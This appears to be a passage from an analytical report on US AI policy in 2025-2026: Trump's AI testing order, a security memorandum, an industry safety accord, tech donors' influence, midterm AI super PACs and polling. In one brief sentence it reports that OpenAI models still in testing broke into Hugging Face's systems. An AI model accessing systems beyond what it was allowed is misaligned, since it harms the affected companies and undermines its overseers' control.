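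The unnamed people also had motives. The source who told Axios that Trump hates regulation also called the order unnecessary and "just something doomers wanted". An opponent of the order would rather credit the president's convictions than a lobbying campaign. Officials who had spent weeks on the draft had reason to blame an outsider instead. Axios attributed the "doomers" remark only to a source, but *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) later attributed it to Sacks.

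Sacks's call is still the best explanation of the timing. The White House had already sent out invitations, there had been no new development in AI that week, and Trump's public reason was close to the argument Sacks had reportedly made in private. But a president who liked the order would probably have signed it despite the call, so Trump's own reluctance probably mattered too.

### A divided industry

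The AI industry was divided over the order, and the industry as a whole did not stop it. Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated that they favoured the voluntary system, and xAI had volunteered for government testing only weeks before Musk's reported call. Part of the industry opposed the order, another part was on its way to Washington to celebrate it, and some companies wanted a compromise that gave the government 14 days instead of 90.

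OpenAI's co-founder had given heavily to Trump's super PAC, yet OpenAI wanted the order and did not get it that day, so donations could explain the outcome only if some donors' money had influence and others' did not. Personal access explains the outcome more simply, since Sacks could get the president on the telephone a few hours before a ceremony. He was a venture capitalist but also a former official and a current adviser, and nobody has shown which of these made Trump listen.

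Trump's coalition was also split. Steve Bannon and other populists had written to him that week asking for tests, and polls found that most Republican voters agreed. Inside the government, a group that reportedly included Bessent wanted the order signed. In *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026), Serena Booth, a Brown University computer scientist who once advised a Democratic-led Senate committee, attributed the "whiplash" to these fractures. Such a split should make a president delay and then sign something weaker, and Trump did both within two weeks.

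### What Trump signed on 2 June

Trump signed the order privately, twelve days after the cancelled ceremony. He had discussed it with his staff and Sacks the day before. The text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets up a procedure with four steps:

1. Within 60 days, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency develop a classified *benchmark*, a standard set of tests, to measure how good a model is at hacking.
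2. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides whether a model is good enough to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with "trusted partners", such as companies that run vital infrastructure.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that the partners can repair their systems early.

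The access period comes before a model's release to trusted partners, and the public might have to wait much longer. Many news reports wrongly described the period as the time before public release.

Most of the order is about the government's own computers. Trump gave agencies 30 days to strengthen their defences and told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with industry, through which companies and officials would together find software flaws and distribute fixes. He also told the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

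Compared line by line, the draft and the signed order are nearly the same document.

| Provision | May draft | Signed order |
|---|---|---|
| Government access before trusted partners | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| Who speaks for the Commerce Department | The director of NIST | The commerce secretary, through the director of NIST |
| Benchmark | Classified, on hacking only | Unchanged |
| Who designates a covered model | The director of the NSA | Unchanged |
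| Compulsory licensing, preclearance or permits | Ruled out | Ruled out in the same words |
| Clearinghouse for software flaws | Led by the Treasury | Unchanged |
| Prosecution of AI-assisted hacking | A priority | Unchanged |

The remaining differences are copy edits, such as changing "U.S. Government" to "Federal Government" and correcting a list in which two items had the same number.

Shortening the period made less legal difference than it seems. Both versions say "up to" and are voluntary, so under the May draft a company could have offered 30 days, one day or none. But officials can ask for the full number of days in a presidential order, and companies that want government contracts may find it awkward to offer less. The law firm Skadden warned its clients about this sort of pressure. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway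 and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer who stays out might be at a disadvantage in winning contracts or becoming a trusted partner.

Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* reports that Sacks secured the 30 days, and that he and Ryan Baasch, Hassett's deputy, pushed for the clause against compulsory licensing. They may well have done so, but they must have succeeded before 21 May, because the clause is already in the draft that Trump refused to sign. Sacks therefore objected to an order that already contained the main protection he wanted.

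The Commerce Department's own efforts explain the change to its role better than donor influence does. The department had been fighting to keep its place in testing, and the new wording added its secretary to the chain of consultation.

### Who won

Observers disagreed about what the result meant. Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vance who now works for the lobbying firm BGR (2026), thought the signed version was "substantially the same" as earlier drafts and called it a minor win for the technology industry. He wrote that Sacks had perhaps won the battle to delay the order but had "lost the war". CSIS reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that the people who want AI built fast still controlled the White House. It thought the 30 days were probably a compromise between them and officials worried about security. Klare thought the June directives showed a more cautious, "custodial" stance.

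They are comparing the order with different things. The industry gained 60 days compared with the May draft, and nearly everything compared with Hassett's drug-style licence. But the order was a step towards oversight compared with the administration's policy in January 2025, when Trump cancelled Biden's reporting duty and put nothing in its place.

The order probably changed little in practice at first, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI already had testing agreements with the Commerce Department. It did bring in agencies that can use classified information. Senator Bernie Sanders said the order did "almost nothing" to protect Americans. Adam Thierer of R Street, criticizing it from the other side, called it a win for the "military-industrial complex" and doubted that the scheme would stay voluntary.

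The order's narrow scope is some of the best evidence that events prompted it. Biden's rules and Trump's own Action Plan had both covered biological weapons as well as hacking. The June benchmark measures only hacking, the one danger that bankers and cabinet secretaries had just seen from a real model. If Trump or his officials had become more worried about AI in general, they would presumably have included other dangers too.

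Mythos put testing on the agenda, and Sacks and some companies then shortened the testing period. But they didn't get rid of the order, which suggests their influence was limited while Mythos existed and the treasury secretary was worried about the banks.

### The memorandum of 5 June

Three days later, according to CFR, Trump signed the national security memorandum that replaced Biden's. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) is mostly about getting AI to soldiers and spies faster. Trump gave the Pentagon and intelligence agencies 120 days to change their purchasing so they could quickly bring in the most advanced models from several companies.

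The memorandum also requires agencies, as far as the law allows, to end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against its policies, including the rule that no supplier may disable or alter a system without the government's approval. An agency head may grant an exception for up to a year and must report it to the White House. Trump did not name Anthropic, but it was the company that had tried to restrict how the Pentagon used its model.

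Trump also demanded AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". *Steerability* means being able to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues the goals people set, and *controllability* means being able to monitor and correct it. He told agencies to prioritise research on both, and told the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days. People who fear losing control of AI want these things too, but Trump's main concern was that the chain of command should control weapons and that no company should be able to interfere.

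In the June order, Trump asked companies to let the government examine their models. In the memorandum, he used the government's position as a customer to apply pressure that he chose not to apply as a regulator, threatening to end the contracts of suppliers that would not cooperate.

### The suspension of Anthropic's models

On 12 June, ten days after an order that ruled out compulsory licensing, Anthropic announced that the Commerce Department had told it by letter to suspend access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* describes the letter as an export control directive. The models went offline. Two days before the announcement, Amodei had published a call for mandatory testing by qualified outsiders, covering hacking, biological weapons, loss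 of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse.

The directive did not violate the June order. The order's licensing clause begins with "Nothing in this section", so it limits only the voluntary testing scheme and does not affect export control law. But the administration had considered a voluntary 90-day period too burdensome, and it had now stopped a company's product with a mandatory directive.

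Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) blames fast-moving technology and clashing personalities, which led officials to hastily use "a blunt instrument" where they needed a precise one. These accounts are also anonymous, and "personality clashes" is a convenient explanation for officials who would rather not defend the decision. One official told Axios that the immediate crisis was over but "longterm we have a problem".

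Frazier and Rozenshtein had predicted something like this in May, warning that a White House without a settled procedure would improvise under pressure and overreact. The June order came too late to prevent it, because agencies had until 1 August to design the testing scheme. The episode also counts against a simple version of the personal explanation. We would not expect a president who just hates regulation to let his government do this to one of the country's leading AI companies, unless the rules he dislikes are those that also bind him.

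### From the July break-in to the accord

In July, OpenAI models still in testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing company. Later that month, Trump said he was looking at "controls".

The June order was poorly suited to an incident like this. Its access period starts when a developer is preparing to share a finished model, but these models caused trouble before any release. Its section on crime targets people who use AI to hack, and the main federal hacking law punishes those who break in knowingly or intentionally. It is unclear who that would be when a model being tested does something its developers did not ask for.

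Agencies produced a testing framework but did not publish it. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), 28 organisations asked Trump on 9 September to release it. They accepted that some details might have to stay secret, but argued that a framework known only to the largest companies would disadvantage small and open-source developers, and that Congress needed to see it before writing a law. The signatories included the free-market Americans for Prosperity and R Street as well as the left-leaning Center for American Progress and Public Citizen. Because the framework is secret, outsiders also cannot tell whether the 30 days that people fought over in May made any difference.

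Three days after that letter, Amodei proposed slowing AI development, and Trump responded by calling fears about AI a hoax. But on 29 September, Trump signed the White House accord with six companies, the same day he signed the order renaming AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, according to the Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

Basu summed up the terms of the accord as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight. The Straits Times adds that the audits are to be independent, that the standards include protection against AI accessing systems without authorisation, and that Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. He also backed a rapid expansion of data centres,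 with a promise that the companies would benefit the places where they build.

The accord's protection against unintended access looks like a direct response to the summer's break-ins, so events seem to have shaped the accord as they had shaped the June benchmark. The independent audits came from the plan for which Trump had mocked Amodei two weeks earlier. Trump accepted the audits but left out the plan's slowdown.

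Meta and Musk's SpaceX joined the accord, although Zuckerberg and Musk had reportedly helped to stop a voluntary testing order four months earlier. They may have changed their minds after the July incident, or the May reports may have exaggerated their opposition. They may also have objected less to scrutiny than to delay. Government testers could have had a model for three months before anyone else under the May draft, while the accord has companies hire auditors and lets them keep their release dates.

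That would fit Trump's objections too. In May he complained of a "blocker", and the promises he accepted in September blocked nothing. The donor explanation and the personal one predict the same accord, because the executives and the president wanted the same thing. The approaching election helps explain why there was an accord at all, since Trump could hardly go on calling the danger a hoax while most voters worried about it. It doesn't explain why the terms were so mild, because voters who wanted slower development would have been happy with stricter ones.

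### China

Trump usually opposed delay on the grounds that China would catch up. An agreement by both countries to accept the same limits would remove much of that problem. Washington and Beijing were considering official discussions of AI's risks before Trump's summit with Xi in May, and they planned another meeting for September.

Trump would not work with other countries on AI safety. Amodei's plan included international coordination, and Trump dismissed it as part of a conspiracy that pleased only China. A week later he told the United Nations that he rejected any global scheme to control AI. The accord he signed that month was between the American government and American companies.

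A country in the lead has respectable reasons to refuse shared limits. It gives up more than its rival does, and it is hard to check whether somebody is secretly training a model in a data centre. But Trump argued publicly that because China has no controls, America must not slow down. That is an argument for seeking an agreement, or at least for finding out whether China would accept one. His refusal suggests that he valued the lead for its own sake, and not only as protection against a reckless competitor. Some in his government seem to have disagreed, since his officials were willing to meet the Chinese.

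### The December deadlines

On 3 December, two months after the accord, the White House set deadlines for some of its promises. The companies are to have outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. A company that misses a deadline will have broken its promise but not the law. Biden had followed his voluntary commitments about three months later with an order that put legal duties on companies.

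The order of the dates is a little strange, because the auditors are due a month before the standards, and an auditor normally checks a company against a standard. The auditors could spend January learning how each company works. Or the companies could help write the standards their own auditors will apply, which would be much closer to what the technology executives had wanted since May.

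## Money records: technology donors and the White House

At least four of the six companies that signed Trump's accord in September 2026 (Google, Meta, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX) had supported his campaign, inauguration or super PAC, directly or through gifts from their leaders. The amounts and dates of many such gifts are public, so they are easier to check than anonymous accounts of telephone calls. The dates are especially useful because a gift can't have caused a promise that the candidate had already made.

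Money can be connected with policy in several ways. A donor may buy a position, getting a politician to do something he would not otherwise have done. A donor may reward a position the politician already holds, which helps the politician win but doesn't change his mind. Or a donor may gain access, a chance to make his case in person, which doesn't always work.

### The promise in Iowa

Trump seems to have first promised to cancel Biden's AI order at a rally in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, on 2 December 2023, 33 days after Biden signed it. The Washington Examiner's *Trump vows to cancel Biden executive order on AI* gives free speech as his reason. He claimed that Alejandro Mayorkas, Biden's homeland security secretary, had used AI to censor political speech, and he promised to ban such censorship on his first day in office. The rally came a few weeks before the Iowa caucus, the first contest for the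 Republican nomination. He also talked about the border, Iran and gender ideology, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. Neither account reports him complaining that the order would slow down AI companies.

The people who later gave Trump the most technology money were not yet funding him when he offered to cancel the order. Musk's large gifts began in July 2024. Sacks had held fundraisers for two of Trump's rivals, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and Vivek Ramaswamy, according to the Los Angeles Times article *In Silicon Valley, more support for Trump is trickling in* (2024). As of May 2024, people in communications and electronics, a category that includes technology companies, had given $18.1 million that year to Biden and his allied groups and $1.4 million to Trump and his. The size of these donations therefore does not explain why Trump, rather than Biden, made that offer.

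| Date | Money | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 December 2023 | | Trump promises to cancel Biden's order |
| 6 June 2024 | Sacks's fundraiser brings in $12 million | |
| July 2024 | Musk begins giving to pro-Trump groups | The Republican platform repeats the promise |
| By October 2024 | Andreessen and Horowitz have given $2.5 million each | |
| December 2024 to January 2025 | Technology companies and executives give to the inauguration | |
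| 20 and 23 January 2025 | | Trump revokes Biden's order and signs his own |
| 23 July 2025 | | The White House publishes the AI Action Plan |
| August 2025 | An AI super PAC network launches with $100 million | |
| 12 September 2025 | The Brockmans' $25 million reaches MAGA Inc. | |
| December 2025 | | Trump signs the order against state AI laws |

So the large gifts did not prompt Trump's promise. He could have made it to attract money later, but then he would probably have talked about innovation rather than censorship, and to an audience other than a crowd of Iowa Republicans.

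Trump's reasons changed after the rally. In January 2025 he still objected to ideological bias, but he also complained of policies that "act as barriers to American AI innovation", as quoted by Fortune (2025). The Republican platform had made both complaints the previous July. Trump or his party therefore added the argument about innovation to the one about censorship between the rally and the platform, while technology investors were joining his campaign. The investors may have given him a better reason for something he already meant to do. He may also not have needed their help, since he had signed an order on American leadership in AI in 2019.

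### The campaign gifts

About 80 people attended Sacks's fundraiser at his home in San Francisco. The invitation asked for up to $300,000 a person or $500,000 a couple. Harmeet Dhillon, a Republican official who attended, reported the $12 million total. The guests included executives from AI and cryptocurrency companies and Vance, whom Trump was considering as his running mate.

Trump spoke for about an hour, partly about AI and about being the victim of deepfakes. A young AI executive responded with a detailed explanation of encrypted keys, presumably because they can help show whether a recording is genuine. The exchange is a small but clear example of the AI industry's access to a candidate. It doesn't seem to have changed Trump's mind much, because he also called AI alarming in his interview with Logan Paul that month.

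The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of Andreessen Horowitz, endorsed Trump on 16 July 2024 in the podcast *Trump Vs. Biden* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024). Their main grievance was Biden's proposal to tax unrealised capital gains, which are increases in the value of assets that the owner hasn't sold. Andreessen called the proposal "the final straw", according to *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump* (Hetzner, 2024). Both men also objected to Biden's policies on cryptocurrency and AI.

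Andreessen said Biden's AI order would create an "OPEC of AI", a cartel of a few large companies. He also said White House officials had told him in a private conversation that the government could classify areas of mathematics, as it had once classified areas of physics. The cartel claim exaggerated the order's effect, since the order required no licences. But Andreessen evidently believed the order threatened his business, and he knew Trump had promised to repeal it.

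Each man gave $2.5 million to a super PAC supporting Trump, according to NPR's *Elon Musk has given $75 million, so far* (2024). The donations look like a reward for positions Trump had already taken, and AI was probably not the main one. *Ben Horowitz will donate to Harris campaign after Trump support* (Carson and McBride, 2024) reports that in October Horowitz told his staff that he and his wife would also make a "significant" donation to Harris, whom they had known for years. He may have been hedging, or he may just have liked Harris personally.

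Musk's gifts were far larger. Shaw and Moore (2024) found in *Elon Musk Spent Over a Quarter Billion to Elect Trump* that he had given at least $264 million since July 2024 to super PACs backing Trump. Wright and Leeds-Matthews reported in *Elon Musk spent more than $290 million on the 2024 election* that the year-end filings brought his total for the election to more than $290 million. About $250 million of this went to his own committee, America PAC, which spent more than $50 million on million-dollar giveaways meant to encourage voters to register.

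### The inauguration

The law does not limit how much a person or company can give to an inauguration, according to KVIA. The Trump Vance Inaugural Committee (2025) reported raising $246.8 million, of which it had refunded $6.2 million, in its July 2025 filing with the Federal Election Commission (FEC). Trump's first inauguration raised $107 million and Biden's raised $62 million, according to The Express Tribune's *Trump raised record-breaking $240 million for inauguration, filings reveal* (2025).

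Altman gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration, according to Al Arabiya's *Trump inauguration raised record $239 million* (2025), and Meta, Amazon, Google and Microsoft each gave about that much or more. The exact sums are uncertain. NOTUS's *Major Corporations Reported Bigger Donations to Trump’s Inauguration Than His Committee Disclosed* found that Amazon and Microsoft told Congress they gave more than the committee reported.

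Amazon, Google and Microsoft had given to earlier inaugurations, but Meta never had, according to The American Bazaar. Trump had once threatened to jail Zuckerberg for life. Meta was worth about $1.6 trillion when it gave $1 million, less than a millionth of its value. "Everybody wants to be my friend," Trump said that month, as Fortune (2024) reports. The gift looks more like inexpensive protection against Trump's hostility than an attempt to buy a change in government policy.

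When a company gives to every new president, its gifts are weak evidence of what it thinks of his AI policy. Trump had also promised to revoke Biden's AI order a year before these gifts arrived.

### Dinner with the president

On 4 September 2025 Trump and the First Lady gave a dinner at the White House for technology leaders. Reporters attended the beginning, and The American Presidency Project published a transcript, *Remarks Prior to a Dinner for Technology Business Leaders* (2025). Ten business leaders spoke before the reporters began asking questions. All ten thanked Trump, and none mentioned a danger from AI. Altman called him "pro-business, pro-innovation" and "a very refreshing change". Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, was grateful that the administration was supporting technology companies "instead of fighting with them". The next day the White House published a selection of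 the compliments as *President Trump, Tech Leaders Unite to Power American AI Dominance* (2025).

Trump asked several guests how much they were investing in the United States. Zuckerberg said at least $600 billion through 2028, and Apple's Cook said $600 billion. Sundar Pichai of Google said $250 billion over two years, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft said $75 to $80 billion a year. These sums are far larger than a $1 million inauguration donation. A president who likes announcing investments may be more grateful for a large building programme than for a donation, but campaign finance records don't cover such programmes.

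The guests also had business with the government. A judge had just spared Google the harshest penalties in an antitrust case, and Trump told Pichai that Biden "was the one that prosecuted that lawsuit". Trump's own Justice Department had filed the case in October 2020, and Biden's took it to trial. When a reporter asked about new tariffs on computer chips, Trump said that companies building in America would not pay them, and that Cook "would be in pretty good shape".

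The dinner is good evidence of access, and the private conversations probably mattered more than the public remarks. Brin mentioned details from an Oval Office discussion with Trump that the reporters had not heard. The evidence that donations bought this access is weaker. The guests ran some of the largest companies in the world, and Biden had also met the heads of four AI companies in May 2023. Bill Gates spoke at the dinner too, though The New York Times had reported in October 2024 that he gave about $50 million to a group supporting Harris. Musk, Trump's largest donor, had quarrelled publicly with him in June and was not among the speakers.

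Some supporters had more regular access to Trump than a dinner gave them. The Free Press reported that Andreessen spent about half his time at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida home, in the weeks after the 2024 election. He later joined the president's council of science and technology advisers, according to CSIS's *Beyond P(doom)*. Sacks became Trump's adviser for AI and crypto about six months after his fundraiser. At the dinner he said it was an honour "to have a foot in each one of these worlds".

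The technology donors probably had the most influence through appointments. Trump had promised to revoke Biden's order before these men supported him, but Sacks then helped review what agencies had done under it and write the Action Plan, and he could still reach Trump by telephone in May 2026. Money may not have been decisive even in appointments. Sacks said he never expected to go into government until Trump came on his podcast, according to Fortune (2025), and presidents like to appoint people they already agree with.

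### The Brockmans' $25 million

Brockman also spoke at the dinner and praised the administration's optimistic approach to AI. Eight days later, MAGA Inc. received $25 million from him and his wife Anna, according to Briefly's *OpenAI exec becomes top Trump donor with $25 million gift*. The gift was almost a quarter of the $102 million that the super PAC raised in the second half of 2025, a total given in Bloomberg Government's *Schwarzman, OpenAI’s Brockman Boost $102 Million Trump War Chest* (2026). Brockman's largest earlier political gift was $5,400 to Hillary Clinton's campaign in 2016. He told WIRED that he wanted to shape AI policy and was not acting out of party loyalty, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI cofounder backs Trump with millions, arguing AI is bigger than politics*.

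The gift came after the revocation, the January order and the Action Plan, so it could have rewarded all three but caused none of them. It came three months before Trump's order against state AI laws, a policy Brockman's side of the industry badly wanted, and that timing is consistent with the gift having bought the order. But the White House had already proposed acting against such laws in July, so at most the gift may have made an existing idea a higher priority.

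Still, the donations to MAGA Inc. are hard to explain as ordinary support for a politician the donors agree with. The super PAC raised $305 million in a little over a year after the 2024 election, five times the previous record for such a period, according to the Brennan Center's *Pro-Trump Super PAC Raises Record-Breaking $305 Million* (2026). Trump cannot run again. Some donors presumably wanted to help other Republicans in the midterms, but those who gave millions to his personal super PAC probably also wanted his goodwill while he is in office.

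The Brennan Center, which campaigns for stricter rules on political money, lists donors to MAGA Inc. who received specific benefits. Jared Isaacman gave $2 million and became head of NASA. Paul Walczak, who had pleaded guilty to tax crimes, received a pardon weeks after his mother gave $1 million, and his application mentioned her political donations. Presidents of both parties have given posts to donors, and a benefit that follows a donation doesn't prove a bargain. A pardon benefits one person and loses the president little support among voters. AI policy is harder to trade for donations because it affects many companies that want different things.

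### What studies of donations have found

Most research on political money is about Congress, where there are thousands of votes to analyse. In *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003), Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder reviewed about 40 studies of whether contributions change how legislators vote. In roughly three-quarters of the cases, contributions had no statistically significant effect or an effect in the wrong direction. The paper also raises a serious objection to the idea that donors buy policy. If a few thousand dollars could secure a law worth billions, companies would give much more than they do.

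In *Quid Pro Quo?* (2020), Anthony Fowler, Haritz Garro and Jörg Spenkuch compared companies that had supported narrow winners with companies that had supported narrow losers. Because the result of a very close election is partly luck, the two groups should otherwise be similar. The researchers found no evidence that supporting a winner made a company more valuable.

There is better evidence that donors give to politicians they agree with. Michael Barber, Brandice Canes-Wrone and Sharece Thrower surveyed more than 2,800 donors for *Ideologically Sophisticated Donors* (2017) and compared their opinions with senators' votes. Donors were more likely to give to senators who voted the way the donors wanted. Andreessen's and Horowitz's gifts to Trump fit this pattern.

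The evidence on access is even stronger because it includes an experiment. For *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman worked with an activist group that asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. The attendees were all donors, but the group revealed this only to randomly chosen offices. Those offices made senior policymakers available three to four times as often as the others.

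Companies seem to donate to politicians for their usefulness more than their opinions. In *Money in Exile* (2016), Eleanor Neff Powell and Justin Grimmer studied legislators who lost their committee seats because their party had done badly in an election. Business donors with an interest in the committee's work then gave those legislators less, although the legislators' opinions had not changed. Companies that give to each new president's inauguration seem to follow a similar pattern.

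These findings may understate the effect of money on Trump. A company's political action committee can give a candidate at most $10,000 across a primary and general election, and the Brockmans gave MAGA Inc. 2,500 times that amount. A president can also sign or postpone an order by himself, while a legislator has one vote among hundreds. Nobody can run Kalla and Broockman's experiment on a president, so although the research suggests that donors most likely influence him by gaining access, it doesn't rule out that their money buys decisions directly.

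### Donors who did not get their way

Musk's record is the strongest evidence against the claim that donors bought Trump's AI policy. He gave the most and wanted more safeguards than Biden's order contained, but Trump revoked that order. In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In August 2024, while he was spending heavily to elect Trump, he said California should probably pass the safety bill that OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed.

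Musk may have had other reasons for donating. He helped to form the Department of Government Efficiency, which cut staff and spending across the federal government, and his companies depend on government contracts and regulators. He may also have become less supportive of regulation once he had his own AI company, and he reportedly opposed the testing order in May 2026, though he denies stopping it. If the largest gift was mainly about something else, the smaller ones may have been too.

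OpenAI did not get the testing order it wanted in May 2026 either, and in September Trump rejected the slowdown that Altman and Musk had endorsed. The donors disagreed with one another, so they could not all have controlled his policy, and Trump tended to side with those whose aims he already shared.

### Biden's donors and the advisers somebody else paid for

Biden also had wealthy donors in the industry. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman gave $10 million in 2024 to Future Forward, the main super PAC for Biden and later Harris, according to NPR. Hoffman had also co-founded Inflection, one of the seven companies that made voluntary commitments to Biden in 2023. He gave the money after Biden had signed his order, so the timing, as with the large gifts to Trump, does not suggest that the gift prompted the policy.

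Philanthropists were more directly connected to the order's contents. In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Politico, October 2023), Brendan Bordelon reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Much of Horizon's money came from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was one of the largest donors to the campaign to elect Biden in 2020.

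Two months later, Bordelon reported in *Think tank tied to tech billionaires played key role in Biden's AI order* that researchers at the RAND Corporation, a large policy research organisation, had helped draft the order and influenced its reporting requirements for powerful models. Open Philanthropy had given RAND more than $15 million that year for work on AI and biosecurity. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, had worked in Biden's White House until 2022.

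Open Philanthropy had spent years funding research on the dangers that the order's firmest duties covered, such as weapons and self-replication. Its grants may help to explain why those dangers got firmer duties than the concerns of labour and civil rights groups did, although the order's basis in a defence law also contributed.

Critics complained that the network distracted Washington from present harms and favoured rules that would protect leading companies, some of which had ties to Open Philanthropy. Andreessen also made the second complaint. But the grants did not go to Biden, and they do not explain his fear of machines that think for themselves, which he attributed to scientists and industry leaders he had met. Grants can pay people who already believe in a danger to write about it, so that a draft is ready when a president becomes worried.

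Other donors funded people with different priorities. Politico reported in March 2022 that a charity founded by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, had indirectly paid two employees of the White House science office. Schmidt was best known in Washington for warning that America might lose the AI race to China.

### The 2026 midterms

By 2026 the AI industry was spending large sums on both sides of the debate over AI safeguards, mainly to influence Congress. An executive order cannot by itself override state laws, so a company that wants one national rule needs Congress to pass a law. Two networks of super PACs competed, each with one arm supporting Democrats and another supporting Republicans.

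| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation and one national standard that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Largest known donors | Andreessen, $25 million; Horowitz, $25 million; the Brockmans, $25 million | Anthropic, $20 million to an affiliated nonprofit; Amodei, $1 million |
| New York's 12th District | More than $8.1 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for him |

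Most of the table comes from Sataua's *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (2026), but the gifts from Anthropic and Amodei come mostly from Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Citation Needed's online tracker, *Beneficiaries*, attributes $75.1 million of the gifts to Leading the Future to AI donors. Three households gave nearly all of that amount. Leading the Future said in April that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Some of the difference may be pledges or money for an affiliated nonprofit that does not have to name its donors.

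Leading the Future began in August 2025, when Trump's policy was already close to what it wanted. Fortune (2025) described the network as aligned with Sacks's existing position on regulation. It was therefore defending White House policy, partly against state legislators such as Bores, who co-wrote New York's AI safety law.

Anthropic said in February 2026 that it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while "vast resources" went to opponents of regulation (WYSU, 2026). It gave money to a nonprofit and stipulated that the money must not go towards elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). The nonprofit nevertheless passed nearly $10 million to a super PAC in the second quarter of 2026. That money could have come from other donors, whose names are not public, but a gift restricted to other purposes still makes it easier for a nonprofit to spend the rest of its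 money on elections.

By late June, groups that favoured safeguards had spent more than their opponents, nearly $28 million against $22 million, according to Fortune (2026). Much of it went on Bores, whom Leading the Future had attacked. He lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher, who also supported AI safety and campaigned on regulating AI.

After that, the networks became more careful. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. In the largest such effort, two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline" and won by more than four points. In total, AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, and most of the Republicans they backed in close races lost, according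 to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

A high success rate would not have proved much either. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn't* (White, 2026) examines Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network whose methods the AI groups copied. By its own account, Fairshake supported winners in 86 of 93 races. White found that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive races. She argues that such groups support likely winners to reward loyalty and look powerful, and that much of their influence comes from legislators' fear of them.

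Trump can't run again, so he had less to fear from these groups, but he still received a good deal of the industry's money. Citation Needed's tracker counts $42 million for Trump out of more than $207 million in political gifts from AI donors during the 2026 election cycle. Other large recipients include committees with opposing goals. In October, Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future finished the election with just over $20 million unspent.

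## Surveys and votes: party coalitions and AI

The AI super PACs of 2026 spent their money on an electorate that mostly wanted more regulation of AI. In October, 66% of Americans wanted more and 12% wanted less, according to *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) by Navigator Research, a progressive polling group. Among Republicans, 61% wanted more. The party explanation could still be right, because a president's coalition also includes investors, activists, state officials and legislators, who may disagree with the voters.

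### Which party worries more

Since 2021, Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation, has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Pew Research Center (2026) swaps the order of the first two answers so that neither gains from always coming first. In June 2026, 52% of the 3,488 adults surveyed were more concerned than excited.

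Public concern about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since then (Pew Research Center, 2026). AI can do far more now than it could in 2023, so better technology has not steadily made the public more worried. Within that steady total, Republicans became less worried after 2023 and Democrats became more worried, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025), which is based on a survey of 5,023 adults.

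| Answer | Under Biden | Under Trump |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI | Republicans 59%, Democrats 46% (2023) | Republicans 50%, Democrats 51% (2025) |
| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI | Republicans 70%, Democrats 54% (2024) | Republicans 61%, Democrats 74% (2026) |
| Little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly | Republicans 60%, Democrats 59% (2024) | Republicans 53%, Democrats 65% (2026) |

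The figures on confidence come from Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 adults conducted that February. On regulation, the gap between the parties went from 16 points in one direction to 13 in the other, as one would expect if people trust a government run by their own side. The gap had already reversed by March 2025, two months after Trump's inauguration, when 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. More Democrats trusted the European Union to do it than trusted their own country.

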